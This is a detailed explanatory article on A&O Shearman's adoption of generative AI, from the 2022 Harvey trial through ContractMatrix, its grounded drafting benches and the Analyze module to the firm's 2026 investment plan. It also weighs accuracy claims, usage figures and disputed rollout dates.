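# Generative AI at A&amp;O Shearman, from the Harvey trial of 2022 to the $1.1bn plan of November 2026

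## What kind of law firm is A&O Shearman, and who ran its AI work?

A&O Shearman is an international law firm headquartered in London. One of its two predecessors, Allen & Overy, was the first customer of Harvey, a San Francisco company whose AI system drafts and analyses legal documents. Allen & Overy began testing the system in 2022. In November 2026, the merged firm told each of its practices to spend at least 3% of its billable hours building AI tools for its own area of law, as Harris-Davison (2026) reported in *A&O Shearman lawyers ordered to sacrifice billable hours to build AI tools*.

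### The merger

Allen & Overy of London and Shearman & Sterling of New York announced their merger on 21 May 2023 and completed it on 1 May 2024. Allen & Overy belonged to the "magic circle", a name for the five most prestigious law firms with headquarters in London. The merger was meant to give both firms access to more markets, according to City AM's *A&O Shearman*. Of the combined 3,900 lawyers, more than 3,000 came from Allen & Overy, according to ABA Journal's *After talks end with 1 BigLaw firm, Shearman announces plans to merge*. The AI work also came from Allen & Overy, which had adopted Harvey and launched its own contract tool before the merger took effect.

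When its merger completed, A&O Shearman (2024) reported having nearly 4,000 lawyers, including about 800 partners, and some 7,000 people in all, across 28 countries. Bloomberg Law ranked it the fourth-largest law firm in the world. Legal Cheek (2026) reported that the partnership shrank from about 740 to about 710 in the firm's second year. A&O Shearman (2026) reported revenue of $3.7bn for the year to 30 April 2026, level with the year before in dollars, and a 14% rise in profit before tax to $1.6bn.

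### Partners, associates and billable time

A law firm's partners own it and share its profit. Associates are qualified, salaried lawyers who do much of the research, drafting and document review under a partner's supervision, and may later become partners. A practice is a group of partners and associates who work in one area of law, such as antitrust or leveraged finance.

Adam Hakki, one of the firm's three leaders, says in A&O Shearman's *We're delivering on our ambition* that all its partners share one global profit pool. Money spent on an experiment in any practice therefore reduces every partner's income. Legal Cheek reports that every partner holds equity. Profit per equity partner averaged $2.9m in the latest year. Dividing the $1.6bn profit by $2.9m gives about 550 partners, so the firm presumably uses a narrower count for that average than Legal Cheek's 710.

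Most of that income starts as billable time. Lawyers record the hours they work on each client's matter, and the firm bills the client for them at an hourly rate. It does not bill for hours spent on training, marketing or writing software. If an associate normally bills 1,800 hours a year at $600 an hour (illustrative figures), three per cent of that time is 54 hours, or $32,400 in fees. LawFuel's *A&O Shearman's $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026) counts such time as lost revenue. That is right when a client would have bought the hours, but in a slack month an associate who builds a tool costs the firm little beyond a salary it was already paying.

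For some work, the firm and the client instead agree on a fixed fee, which stays the same however many hours the job takes. The type of fee affects who benefits when software makes lawyers faster. Suppose a job takes 100 hours at $600 an hour, and AI cuts it to 70 hours. Under hourly billing, the invoice drops from $60,000 to $42,000 and the client keeps the whole saving. Under a fixed fee of $60,000, the client still pays $60,000 and the firm has 30 hours to use on other work. But if the job overruns, the firm absorbs the extra cost.

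A&O Shearman still bills most of its work by the hour, but LawFuel reported that its fixed-fee income has risen 15% in two years, partly thanks to AI. LawFuel expects clients to accept these fixed fees only until they learn how little time the work now takes. They would then presumably press for a lower price on the next job, so the firm's gain from any one tool may not last.

### What a language model does for a lawyer

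A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what should come next. Given a document and an instruction, it can write a summary, a comparison or a draft, work that associates have traditionally done by hand. For example, a lawyer with a 200-page loan agreement might ask for a page on what the borrower has promised to do. The lawyer could then ask for a list of differences between the default clause and the firm's precedent (the standard wording its lawyers reuse), followed by replacement wording to send to the other side.

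The same mechanism causes the weakness. The model produces likely text, which can be false. Because most contracts of a certain type cap liability, it may report a cap in one that has none. It may also cite a judgment that no court gave. A false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one, so the lawyer has to go back to the document to catch it. A contract binds the parties to its exact words, and one wrong figure or missing "not" can change who owes what. Checking uses up some of the time saved, and it requires someone who knows what the clause should look like.

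One partial remedy is grounding, which ties the model's output to documents that the lawyer supplies or the firm has approved. The other is a rule about who is responsible for the result. Microsoft's *How A&O Shearman is reshaping law with trailblazing AI tool* assigns that responsibility to an expert who stays involved throughout. In November 2026 the firm again emphasised that qualified lawyers remain responsible for all legal advice, according to Chronicle.lu's *A&O Shearman Announces €1bn AI Investment* (2026). Both are promises about procedure, made by a supplier and its customer, and neither comes with an error rate. The problem remained in July 2026, when citation checking was among the difficulties that the firm's lawyers wanted start-ups to solve, according to A&O Shearman's announcement of that year's start-up programme (2026).

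### aosphere and Fuse

Allen & Overy was selling legal knowledge online two decades before it tried Harvey. Its derivatives lawyers kept getting the same questions from bank clients and had no clear way to charge for the answers. In 2001 the firm hired Marc-Henri Chamay, a computer engineer who had worked at Merrill Lynch and Reuters. Chamay recalled in Legal Business' *If it ain't broke…* that the idea was to put the answers in one central place. Clients paid a subscription to consult it.

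The service opened in 2002 as Derivative Services and took the name aosphere in 2015. It grew slowly at first, with around 40 clients by 2008 and 100 by 2011. By about 2016 it had 298 clients. The 22 lawyers responsible for its content then had well over ten years' experience on average. Subscribers could look up, for example, the shareholding disclosure rules of many countries without instructing a lawyer in each.

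aosphere was a good business but a small one. In 2022 it made a profit of £5.4m on turnover of nearly £21m with 41 staff, according to Legal Futures' *PE investor takes next step into law with deal for A&O spinoff*. Allen & Overy's own client revenue in its last year before the merger was £2.2bn, about a hundred times aosphere's turnover. Chamay thought law firms seldom try this because a product needs investment before anyone can sell it, and lawyers are used to charging for work straight away. Under the 3% plan of 2026, the partners would have to accept the same delay on a much larger scale.

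On 30 October 2023 Allen & Overy (2023) announced that the private equity firm Inflexion and a US investor, Endicott Capital, would invest in aosphere, Allen & Overy's most established online product, and make it a stand-alone company. Aosphere left the group on 8 February 2024, and Allen & Overy kept what it called a significant minority stake. The firm launched a new online product in the same months. The aosphere deal made the firm's final results as a separate business look better, which A&O Shearman (2025) acknowledged when it warned against comparing those results with the first figures after the merger.

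Fuse, the firm's technology incubator, brings in products from other companies. Allen & Overy announced it on 28 March 2017 as a space for 60 people in its London offices, where technology companies would work beside lawyers and clients, as Legal IT Insider's *Developments in tech are transforming our industry* (2017) reported. Eight companies made up the first group that September, according to Legal IT Professionals' *First group of tech companies confirmed*. Shruti Ajitsaria, a credit derivatives lawyer, has run Fuse since it started. The firm rarely invests in the companies because, Ajitsaria told Thomson Reuters, she wants to be able to recommend them to clients for the clients' benefit and not the firm's.

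Fuse has supported almost 100 businesses. Its tenth group, announced in July 2026, has 18 members, including nine legal technology companies that the firm picked from 315 applicants. Each member gets a partner as a mentor during the seven-month programme. Fuse is an inexpensive way for the firm to see what outsiders are building and what its clients want from them, though the products belong to other companies.

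### David Wakeling and the Markets Innovation Group

The firm's habit of building its own software owes most to David Wakeling, a finance lawyer who qualified as a solicitor in 2003. In the summer of 2015, as a junior partner, Wakeling proposed a system called MarginMatrix. New rules would soon require banks to post collateral against derivatives that did not pass through a clearing house, and each bank would have to prepare the paperwork for thousands of contracts to comply. The firm let Wakeling step away from client work to build a prototype, which was ready that September. Deloitte, the accountancy group, then agreed to supply staff to put the service into operation, and seven of the world's 15 largest banks signed up.

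MarginMatrix encoded the legal rules of several jurisdictions and assembled documents from them, without using a language model. Allen & Overy claimed savings for it that resemble those now claimed for legal AI. Legal Business reported the firm's estimate that a document which had taken a lawyer three hours now took three minutes, and that one person could process a bank's 10,000 contracts in 12 weeks, compared with 15 years of lawyers' hours. The second figure is the first multiplied by 10,000, since 30,000 hours is about 15 working years and 500 hours is about 12 working weeks. It leaves no time for checking a document or negotiating it with the other side. Legal Business also called the firm's new ventures a tiny proportion of its revenues, which were then £1.31bn.

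Wakeling went on to head the Markets Innovation Group (MIG), the team that later chose Harvey. Tom Roberts, who had worked on MarginMatrix, was a founding partner of the group, according to Allen & Overy's *Tom Roberts*. The group's next tools included BrexitMatrix and IBORMatrix. According to Allen & Overy's *Francesca Bennetts*, IBORMatrix used AI to help clients move their contracts off LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark that was being phased out. All three products were built for changes in the rules or the market that force large institutions to amend many similar contracts by a deadline, which lets a law firm spread the cost of software over many documents.

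MIG is a mixed team of lawyers, developers and technologists from several practices and countries. It also draws on the firm's consultants and project managers, according to A&O Shearman's *Markets Innovation Group*. It relies on other teams in the firm for specialist law. For instance, it worked with the regulatory and finance teams on a tool to deal with new EU banking rules. Bennetts, now a partner in the group, said in A&O Shearman's *AI leadership* that the amount of time lawyers have put into the firm's tools sets it apart. The 2026 plan therefore extends to every practice work that a small group had been doing for years.

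Wakeling has risen with the firm's AI work and is now Global Head of the AI Group, an elected member of the firm's board and chair of its AI Steering Committee, according to A&O Shearman's *David Wakeling*. The AI Group advises clients on AI law and includes the lawyers and developers who build the firm's tools. Much of what the public knows about those tools comes from Wakeling, who sets the strategy, is responsible for the products and sells advice on AI.

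### Timeline

- November 2022: Allen & Overy begins testing Harvey.
- February 2023: The *Financial Times* reports that the firm has introduced an AI chatbot to its lawyers.
- 21 May 2023: Allen & Overy and Shearman & Sterling announce their merger.
- 30 October 2023: Allen & Overy announces the aosphere deal with Inflexion and Endicott Capital.
- December 2023: The firm launches ContractMatrix, a contract tool that it built with Harvey and Microsoft.
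- 8 February 2024: aosphere leaves the Allen & Overy group.
- 1 May 2024: The merger takes effect and the firm becomes A&O Shearman.
- April 2025: A&O Shearman begins rolling out AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, for antitrust, cybersecurity, fund and loan work.
- July 2025: A&O Shearman launches Analyze, which checks documents against a set of required terms.
- Later in 2025: The firm launches ContractMatrix Vantage, for legal analysis of large sets of documents.
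- 8 July 2026: Fuse announces its tenth group of companies.
- 5 November 2026: The firm commits $1.1bn to AI over five years, most of it in lawyers' time.

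## How did the firm come to give Harvey to 3,500 lawyers?

Harvey was less than a year old when Allen & Overy began testing it in November 2022. Its founders, Winston Weinberg and Gabriel Pereyra, shared an apartment in San Francisco. Weinberg was a first-year litigation associate at the US law firm O'Melveny & Myers, and Pereyra had done AI research at Google and Meta, according to *From Roommates to Billionaires* (Ambrogi, 2026).

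### Harvey's founding

Harvey grew out of a landlord-tenant case at O'Melveny. Weinberg knew nothing about that area of law and tried GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He and his co-founder then had the model answer 100 questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit, using a long prompt that led it through California's tenancy statutes step by step. They showed the answers to three landlord-tenant lawyers without mentioning AI. For 86 of the questions, at least two of the three lawyers would have sent the answer unchanged, Weinberg recalled in TechCrunch's *Inside Harvey* (2025). OpenAI's *Harvey* omits the two-out-of-three threshold, which makes the lawyers seem unanimous. Neither account includes a check on whether the 86 answers were correct, and a tenant's question on a public forum is usually far simpler than what a multinational bank asks Allen & Overy.

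Harvey's founders emailed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its general counsel, Jason Kwon, and made their pitch on a call on 4 July. The OpenAI Startup Fund became Harvey's first institutional investor. Harvey raised this seed money in August 2022, according to its *Careers*, and the amount, $5m, became public in November. Wiggers reported in *Harvey, which uses AI to answer legal questions, lands cash from OpenAI* that the company then had a team of five.

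OpenAI also gave Harvey access to GPT-4, a much stronger model, before its public release. The founders told Ambrogi that this changed what they could build. They still had trouble finding users for their product, and sent thousands of LinkedIn messages asking people to look at it. Allen & Overy was their first major customer.

### From a closed test to the whole firm

Wakeling, the head of MIG, saw a demonstration of Harvey in the autumn of 2022, according to ABA Journal's *Law firms moving quickly on AI weigh benefits with risks and unknowns*. The firm first let a small group of lawyers try Harvey in a sandbox, a closed environment isolated from the firm's other systems. During this stage, Wakeling said in Partnership on AI's *Shaping the Future of AI Policy*, MIG worked out what lawyers could use Harvey for and what might go wrong, wrote governance rules and set up a way for users to report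 back. It also reviewed the product's security and how it would fit the firm's existing technology.

The wider trial began in November 2022. The firm has not said how many lawyers were in the first group or how long they used the system before then. It cannot have been long, because the firm went from a demonstration to a firm-wide trial within a single autumn and winter.

The firm also created an AI steering group to set strategy, and a group of early adopters called the AI Brains Trust. The early adopters looked for uses in their own practices and told the rest of the firm what worked badly, according to Allen & Overy's *Responsible AI*. Lawyers saw a list of rules before they could use Harvey. The firm revised the list as regulation and its own view of the risks changed, but kept the rule that whoever uses an output must validate it.

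Accounts of the training differ. A spokesperson for the firm said in Legal IT Insider's *Allen & Overy breaks the internet (and new ground) with co-pilot Harvey* that nobody needed training, only a short list of parameters and tips. Karen Buzard, a partner in New York, later described a robust training and verification programme to ABA Journal. Both may be accurate, because judging Harvey's answers takes much more skill than typing in a question.

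### The announcement and its numbers

On 15 February 2023 the firm announced that it had integrated Harvey into its global practice, for more than 3,500 lawyers in 43 offices. By the end of the trial, around 3,500 lawyers had asked it about 40,000 questions for their day-to-day client work, according to Allen & Overy's *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023).

The 40,000 questions average about 11 per lawyer over roughly three months, or less than one a week. The trial reached many lawyers, but most of them can't have used Harvey much. Pereyra said in an interview for LawNext's *As Allen & Overy Deploys GPT-Based Legal App Harvey Firmwide* (2023) that the firm had used it in 50 languages and 250 practice areas. Spread evenly, the questions come to 160 per practice area. That is enough to find out which tasks suit the tool, but weak evidence of how often it goes wrong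 in any one field.

According to the Financial Times' *Allen & Overy introduces AI chatbot to lawyers in search of efficiencies*, 3,500 is the number of people who had access to Harvey. If 3,500 lawyers had also asked it questions, then practically everyone with access had tried it. That is possible over three months, but the firm may have counted accounts rather than active users.

Pereyra told LawNext that almost a quarter of the firm used Harvey daily and about 80% used it monthly. A quarter of 3,500 is 875 people. If each had asked one question on each of about 60 working days, they alone would have asked 52,500, more than were asked in the whole trial. Daily use on that scale can only have developed towards the end.

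Casetext, a US legal research company, was testing a rival assistant called CoCounsel over much the same period. More than 400 lawyers had used it over 50,000 times by its launch on 1 March 2023, according to Legal IT Professionals' *Casetext Unveils CoCounsel*. That is up to about 125 uses each, roughly ten times Allen & Overy's average. The comparison is rough because Casetext's testing ran for about six months, a "use" of CoCounsel may not equal a question to Harvey, and Casetext's testers were presumably keener than the lawyers at a whole firm.

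The firm published no accuracy results with the announcement. Wakeling spoke of "amazing results" without giving any, and the firm's later accounts of the rollout contain no error rate. Harvey's founders told LawNext that in contract review they had cut invented content "basically to zero" and that the system made fewer errors than a contract attorney, but they offered no data. The accuracy figures that OpenAI published in 2024 are for a later model, which it trained with Harvey on US case law. Lawyers at ten large firms preferred that model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy because, according to Weinberg, the lawyers usually preferred the answers for being longer and fuller.

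The firm also gave inconsistent accounts of whether Harvey would save money. It told the Financial Times that Harvey would not reduce billable hours or save money for the firm or its clients, though later versions might "eventually" cut costs. Yet in its press release it promised clients more cost-effective work, and a spokesman said in Legal Futures' *Ask me anything* that saving each lawyer a few hours a week would add up to a significant saving. The firm called the rollout a "significant purchase decision" but did not disclose the price.

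### What Harvey was in early 2023

The firm's examples of what a lawyer could ask Harvey for included a five-slide outline for an Indian bank on EU market abuse rules, and an email explaining how Delaware and New York law differ on what counts as a material adverse effect in a merger. Harvey could also check whether a lease clause broke California law and, if so, rewrite it.

The text came from an OpenAI model that Harvey had adapted for law. The founders described three layers of training to LawNext. OpenAI had trained the base model on general internet text. Harvey then trained it further on case law and legal reference material, and planned a last round for each customer on that customer's own templates and past work. This last step is fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples so that its answers resemble them. Pereyra compared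 the layers to school, law school and an associate's first years at a particular firm. Harvey could also tune a model for a single case or transaction.

Each firm's model was to stay separate, so that what Allen & Overy's lawyers taught their model would not improve other firms' models. Weinberg added that separation was also necessary within a firm, because a model trained on every client's files might reveal one client's information to a lawyer working for another.

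Harvey may have had little of this tuning in February 2023. A law firm's past work is full of client information, and Allen & Overy said it would keep client data out of Harvey until it knew this was safe. Weinberg later conceded to TechCrunch that much of the product's power in 2023 and 2024 came from the underlying model and work on the interface. The lawyers in the trial were probably using something closer to an early version of OpenAI's best model, with legal adaptations, than to a system tuned to Allen & Overy's drafting.

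### What "exclusive launch partnership" meant

The firm's release called the deal an exclusive launch partnership in its title but did not define the term. Wim Dejonghe, the senior partner, said only that Allen & Overy was proud to be the first law firm to partner with Harvey. The exclusivity evidently covered the launch, not the product. On the day of the announcement, Harvey's founders told LawNext that other firms were preparing to deploy it, some in particular practices and some across the whole firm. Legal IT Insider reported that several firms had taken part in the beta test and named Quinn Emanuel, a US litigation firm, among those said to be working with Harvey.

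A month later the accountancy group PwC announced a deal giving it exclusive access to Harvey among the Big Four accountancy firms, for a network of more than 4,000 legal professionals, according to PwC (2023). So Harvey could sell a form of exclusivity twice in four weeks by defining the group differently each time. In April 2023 Harvey raised another $21m in a round led by the venture capital firm Sequoia, according to LawNext's *Harvey AI Raises $21M in a Series A Round Led by Sequoia* (2023). The London firm Macfarlanes announced a firm-wide rollout that September.

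Allen & Overy had said in its release that the deal would give it a significant competitive edge. Its head start in access lasted months at most. Any longer-lasting edge had to come from the experience its lawyers gained, or from tuning and tools that Harvey's other customers could not buy.

### The disputed dates and model

The trial began in November 2022 and the firm announced the rollout in February 2023, but accounts differ on when the trial became a deployment. In 2024, Allen & Overy's *Artificial Intelligence* said that the firm had become the first in the world to deploy generative AI at enterprise level, meaning across the whole organisation, in February 2023. After the merger, A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence* gave the same month. But Harvey's customer story about the firm and Wakeling's interview with Partnership on AI both put the deployment in December 2022. The firm's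 April 2025 announcement of its AI agents says 2022, and A&O Shearman's current profile of Wakeling says that deployment began towards the end of that year. An undated post, Allen & Overy's *Tracking the Use of Generative AI in the Legal Profession*, gives the earliest date, with the firm integrating the technology in November 2022.

These dates may refer to different events. A trial open to 3,500 people is hard to tell from a deployment, and the firm could have given everyone access in December and bought the product in February. But no source from the time mentions December. In *Are we entering a new era of AI lawyers?*, a July 2023 article for the solicitors' regulator, Wakefield wrote that the firm began using Harvey in February after testing it since November. February is the safer date for the finished rollout. The firm started giving the December date only after rivals had adopted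 similar tools, when a few extra weeks made its claim to be first look stronger.

The release exists in two versions. The copy on the firm's website describes the Harvey in the trial as "based on GPT-4", but the copy that Legal IT Professionals published as *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with AI chatbot platform Harvey* omits those words. The Law Gazette and LawNext named GPT-3 as the model, while Legal IT Insider's reporter understood it to be GPT-4.

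OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two weeks earlier, Casetext had told Legal IT Insider that it could not say which model it used (*Casetext unveils AI legal assistant*). It named GPT-4 once OpenAI had announced it. Allen & Overy may have faced the same restriction in February and added the words to its website later.

The trial probably did use GPT-4. Harvey became the first company to build on that model in 2022, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Harvey*. Sequoia had just invested in Harvey and had reason to flatter it, but Casetext was also working with GPT-4 from October 2022, according to National Magazine's *Law's AI revolution is here*. OpenAI was therefore giving legal start-ups the model before the trial began.

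### Was Allen & Overy first?

The claim has changed over the years. In February 2023 the firm called itself the first law firm to use generative AI based on OpenAI's GPT models, and LawNext thought this appeared to be true. But it is doubtful, because some of the lawyers who tested Casetext's CoCounsel were probably using an OpenAI model as early as Allen & Overy's were. Casetext had tested the product for six months before launching it on 1 March, including with a dozen major law firms and roughly 150 firms of all sizes, according to LawNext's *Casetext Launches Co-Counsel, Its OpenAI-Based Legal Assistant* (2023).

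Fisher Phillips, a US employment firm with 500 lawyers, was already using CoCounsel throughout the firm when the product launched. Fisher Phillips (2023) later described itself as the first major law firm to deploy GPT-4's output in that form. It did not say when its firm-wide use began, so it is uncertain whether its rollout or Harvey's came first. The two announcements were two weeks apart.

Allen & Overy was the first large international law firm to announce that it had given a generative AI system to all its lawyers. The Financial Times called it the first known case within the magic circle. Few other firms were using the technology. In a Thomson Reuters survey of mid-sized and large law firms in April 2023, reported by ABA Journal, 3% of respondents were using generative AI and 60% had no current plans to.

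### Early doubts about accuracy and client data

Critics worried most about invented content. Alex Hamilton, chief executive of Radiant Law, told Legal IT Insider that the technology does not show how confident it is and that its fluent answers lull people. He added that people are bad at checking things that seem fine and at noticing what is missing. The technology chief of one of Britain's 50 largest law firms thought the accuracy problem would take five to ten years to fix and did not see how Allen & Overy had solved it in a few months. The investor Zach Abramowitz replied that junior lawyers already miss things every day and would miss fewer with the technology.

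Allen & Overy answered that a lawyer would review all output. Its spokesperson also mentioned safeguards in the model, and argued that invented content was inherently less of a problem in law because of the kind of questions lawyers ask. That last argument looked weak after March 2023, when a lawyer filed a brief in a New York federal court citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Review is a better defence, though it does less for Hamilton's second point. A lawyer who checks every sentence of a draft will catch a false one but may not notice that an exception is missing. Thomas Wood, a data scientist at the solicitors' regulator, said at a conference in 2023 that people often stop thinking when a computer tells them what to do. Within the firm, Francesca Bennetts of MIG compared Harvey to an articulate 13-year-old who gives convincing answers without knowing the limits of their knowledge.

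The firm told the Financial Times that it had not yet informed clients about Harvey, and its spokesperson told Legal IT Insider that it does not formally consult clients about new internal tools. The release had advertised contract analysis and due diligence, which normally require client documents, but the firm was keeping client data out of Harvey. So the 40,000 questions "for day-to-day client work" were presumably general ones, about the law or a first draft, with the client's details removed. If so, the trial barely tested the document-heavy work that takes up many of lawyers' hours.

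The technology chief who doubted Harvey's accuracy also thought that law firms were training a future competitor. Pereyra's promise to keep each firm's model separate addresses part of that objection, but it does not cover what Harvey learns about which tasks lawyers give the system and which of those tasks it can do. In 2025 Weinberg told TechCrunch that the company was collecting a "tremendous amount" of such data, and called it one of Harvey's two largest advantages over competitors.

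## Why and how did it build ContractMatrix with Microsoft and Harvey?

Allen & Overy launched ContractMatrix, its tool for drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts, on 21 December 2023, ten months after it announced the Harvey rollout. Other law firms were using Harvey by then. ContractMatrix ran partly on Harvey's model, but Allen & Overy designed the tool and connected it to collections of approved contract wording that Harvey's other customers did not have.

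### What a general assistant left undone

In early 2023, a lawyer using Harvey typed a request, and the model composed a reply from its training and whatever the lawyer had pasted in. That suits an outline or a general question of law, but in a contract negotiation the other side sends back a long Word document full of small changes, and the lawyer has to decide whether the client can accept each one. The answer is often in documents the client or the firm already has, such as the client's template or contracts from the last few deals in which the same point came up.

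According to Harvey's customer story, the firm had found that drafting, summarisation, clause comparison and precedent searches took too much of its lawyers' time. A general assistant could help with drafts and summaries straight away. But it could not search the firm's precedents without access to them, and in early 2023 the firm was keeping client data out of Harvey. A contract tool needed to store those documents securely, search them and put the results into the contract the lawyer was working on.

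The firm also wanted a product to sell. It planned from the start to offer ContractMatrix as software as a service, meaning customers pay to use a program that runs on the supplier's systems. Allen & Overy was a customer of Harvey, and ContractMatrix would make it a supplier as well, as it had been with aosphere.

### Who supplied what

Legal IT Insider's *A&O launches contract drafting & review tool* reported that David Wakeling's Markets Innovation Group built the tool. Lawyers elsewhere in the firm tried early versions and suggested changes. A&O Shearman later said that hundreds of lawyers help to build its AI products, and called their legal expertise part of its technology. The firm also designed the controls. For example, Microsoft said the firm restricted how the tool operates in highly sensitive fields, such as those involving vulnerable groups.

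Harvey supplied its model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send text to another and get a result back. Lawyers could therefore use the model in ContractMatrix without opening Harvey. Wakeling said in the customer story that the firm had known from the outset that it would use Harvey's model, which he called the most finely tuned for legal professionals.

Microsoft supplied Azure, the cloud computing platform that runs ContractMatrix and stores its data. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service also gave the tool direct access to several of OpenAI's models. Harvey was built on OpenAI's models too. Allen & Overy did not explain at the launch which tasks went to Harvey and which to the other models. The choice may have made little difference, since much of Harvey's capability in 2023 came from the underlying model.

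Building on Microsoft's Azure had practical advantages. In 2023 it was the only large cloud platform that sold access to OpenAI's models. Many of the firm's clients already used Microsoft products, so their technology departments had less to approve and their lawyers had less to learn. Wakeling told Microsoft that a tool of this flexibility and scale would have been "unthinkable" without Azure, though this was a customer's praise published on the supplier's website.

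A&O Shearman, in its profile of Wakeling, calls ContractMatrix the first collaboration between a law firm and Microsoft to develop an AI tool. Microsoft more cautiously called the firm one of the first law firms to build a tool on Azure. Both can be true, because a firm can build on Azure without Microsoft's close involvement. Neither has described how much of the design or programming Microsoft's staff did.

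### How the tool handles a clause

Lawyers can use ContractMatrix in a web browser or as a Microsoft Word add-in. It centres on what the firm calls benches, which are libraries of templates and past contracts. Users can set up separate benches for different types of contract, according to *ContractMatrix by A&O Shearman LLP*, an entry in Legaltech Hub's directory of legal software. They can search a bench for any clause agreed in the past, ask a model open questions about some or all of a contract, or have it draft or redraft a clause.

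The following example is an illustration, with invented figures and wording. A company is buying software services for £2m a year, and the supplier has sent its own draft contract. It contains this cap on the supplier's liability:

> The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the Charges paid in the three months before the claim.

Three months of charges come to £500,000. The buyer's lawyer opens the draft in Word and selects the buyer's bench for technology contracts. A search for liability caps finds the buyer's template, which sets the cap at 150% of a year's fees, and a signed contract in which the buyer accepted 125%. The lawyer asks for a redraft that follows the template. The program sends the model the supplier's clause, the wording from the bench and the instruction, and the model proposes a replacement:

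> The Supplier's total liability in each contract year shall not exceed 150% of the Fees payable for that year. This limit does not apply to a breach of clause 14.

The replacement appears in the draft as a tracked change, which the lawyer can accept, reject or edit. The cap is now £3m, as the buyer wanted, but the clause has two mistakes. It uses the template's term "Fees", which the supplier's draft never defines because it uses "Charges" instead. Its exception to the cap also refers to clause 14, which covers confidentiality in the template but notices in the supplier's draft. If the lawyer accepted the change as it stands, the exception would apply to breaches of the notices clause, and the cap would still limit what the buyer could recover for leaks of its confidential data.

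Tracked changes make the first kind of checking easy because they show the lawyer all of the model's proposed edits, but they do not draw attention to the text it left unchanged. If another clause, 20 pages later, removes the supplier's liability for lost data altogether, the higher cap is worth much less, and the lawyer could not tell this from the redrafted clause alone.

### What grounding prevents

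The bench is the tool's main protection against invented content. Allen & Overy's *A&O launches SaaS partnership with Microsoft and Harvey* (2023) described the tool as "designed to reduce hallucinations" (confident but false output) by grounding the model in benches of high-quality legal knowledge. LegalSifter's *Some thoughts prompted by Allen & Overy's ContractMatrix* identifies the method as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the user's request.

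When the model is given the buyer's template, it will most likely produce wording close to the template's, rather than an average of the liability caps in its training data, most of which other lawyers wrote for other clients. Grounding also lets the lawyer check the proposal against the source clause. A plain search of the bench is safer still, because it returns a clause that someone wrote rather than one the model might have made up.

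Grounding changes only what the model receives with each request. If the buyer raises its standard cap to 200%, someone can replace the template in the bench and the next draft will follow it. Tuning changes the model itself, so the same update would require more training. Allen & Overy also offered to tune models for individual clients by "a variety of methods", which it did not list.

Several kinds of error can still occur with grounding. The search may pick the wrong source, such as a precedent written for suppliers when the client is the buyer. The model may copy a detail that does not fit, as it did with clause 14, or blend two precedents into a clause that neither client approved. It may also follow a precedent that is no longer safe because the law has changed. These mistakes can be harder to notice than a wholly invented clause because the wording is familiar and mostly right.

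LegalSifter, which sells its own contract review software, raised a more basic concern about the quality of what Allen & Overy called "gold-standard precedents". In a post, the company accepts that grounding avoids the danger of a model absorbing masses of public contracts and repeating their flaws. But a firm's own precedents have flaws too. A signed contract is an especially doubtful guide, since it records what a client settled for. The buyer in the example accepted 125% once, perhaps because it needed the software quickly. If the tool treats that figure as the standard, the buyer's next negotiation will start from that old concession.

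A client that licenses ContractMatrix uses its own templates and past contracts, partly to keep each client's documents confidential, so its results depend on the quality of those documents. A bank with well-kept templates should do well, but a company with scattered and inconsistent contracts would first have to sort them out, because the software cannot determine which of several conflicting clauses is right.

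Users can also draft without the benches, according to Legaltech Hub, which describes drafting with the AI models as an alternative to using the stored precedents. A clause drafted that way draws only on the model's training and the open contract, which is much closer to what Harvey already offered. Wakeling told Microsoft that there is "always a cross verification" against the AI's suggestions, but did not say whether the software or the lawyer does it. The firm has not said how much grounding reduces the error rate.

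### From launch to Microsoft's marketplaces

More than 1,000 of the firm's lawyers, about a third, were already using ContractMatrix when it launched. Many had helped test and develop it, so they were probably more enthusiastic and skilled than later users. The firm's claim that the tool saved around seven hours in some contract negotiations dates from the same period.

Five large clients had agreed terms to start in January 2024. The firm did not name them or say what they would pay. Bloomberg Law's *Allen & Overy Develops AI Contract Tool for Clients, Market* (2023) noted that the firm also intended the tool for "wider market use". Allen & Overy planned to sell it through two Microsoft online shops, AppSource for business applications and the Azure Marketplace for software that runs on Azure. It said it would be the only law firm in the world offering such a product this way.

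ContractMatrix was on both marketplaces by May 2024, when Microsoft published its account. Wakeling was then in discussions with "hundreds" of potential customers and had found interest in the tool on visits to Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The number that signed is not public. Harvey's customer story describes the licensees as life sciences organisations, financial institutions, sovereign wealth funds and technology companies. Firms like A&O Shearman already advise such organisations, so the marketplaces may have mattered more as a convenient way for existing clients to buy than as a way to find customers.

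The *ContractMatrix* listing on Microsoft Marketplace shows no price, which suggests that A&O Shearman negotiates one with each customer. The listing advertises access to "your gold-standard precedents", meaning the customer's, along with risk management and governance designed by the firm's lawyers. Legaltech Hub lists law firms with 100 or more lawyers as part of the tool's target audience. The firm was therefore prepared to sell the tool to competitors, even though it had first presented generative AI as a competitive edge.

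Outside opinion of the product is favourable, but there is little of it. The product won a *Financial Times* award for innovation in generative AI tools in 2024. The legal directory Chambers places the firm in Band 3 worldwide for contract lifecycle management, which means handling contracts from first draft to expiry. Clients told Chambers that the firm's people were "brilliant" at helping them think through automation and had taken time to introduce what the tool could do. This service matters because the product's results depend so much on how a customer sets up its benches, but the clients' praise is not evidence of how well the tool reviews a contract.

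### Analyze

The original tool helped a lawyer who already knew which clause to look at. On 22 July 2025 the firm launched Analyze, a module that reviews the whole contract and finds the clauses that need attention. It compares the contract with a playbook, a written set of the positions a client will accept on each point. It then lists the issues, marked red, amber or green, and suggests changes to bring the contract into line with the playbook.

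In the liability example, the playbook might mark a cap of at least 150% of annual fees green, one between 100% and 150% amber, and anything lower red. The supplier's three-month cap is 25% of annual fees, so it would come up red with a proposed replacement, and the lawyer would start from a list of problems instead of reading the contract from page one.

Someone has to write the playbook first, and that takes skill. A partner may know from experience that a client will accept 125% from a supplier it depends on but never from a new one. Before Analyze can use that judgement, it has to be written as a rule that a model can apply to unfamiliar wording. This work is much more worthwhile when a client has many similar contracts to review than for a single unusual deal. Later in 2025, A&O Shearman extended the approach to large sets of documents with ContractMatrix Vantage.

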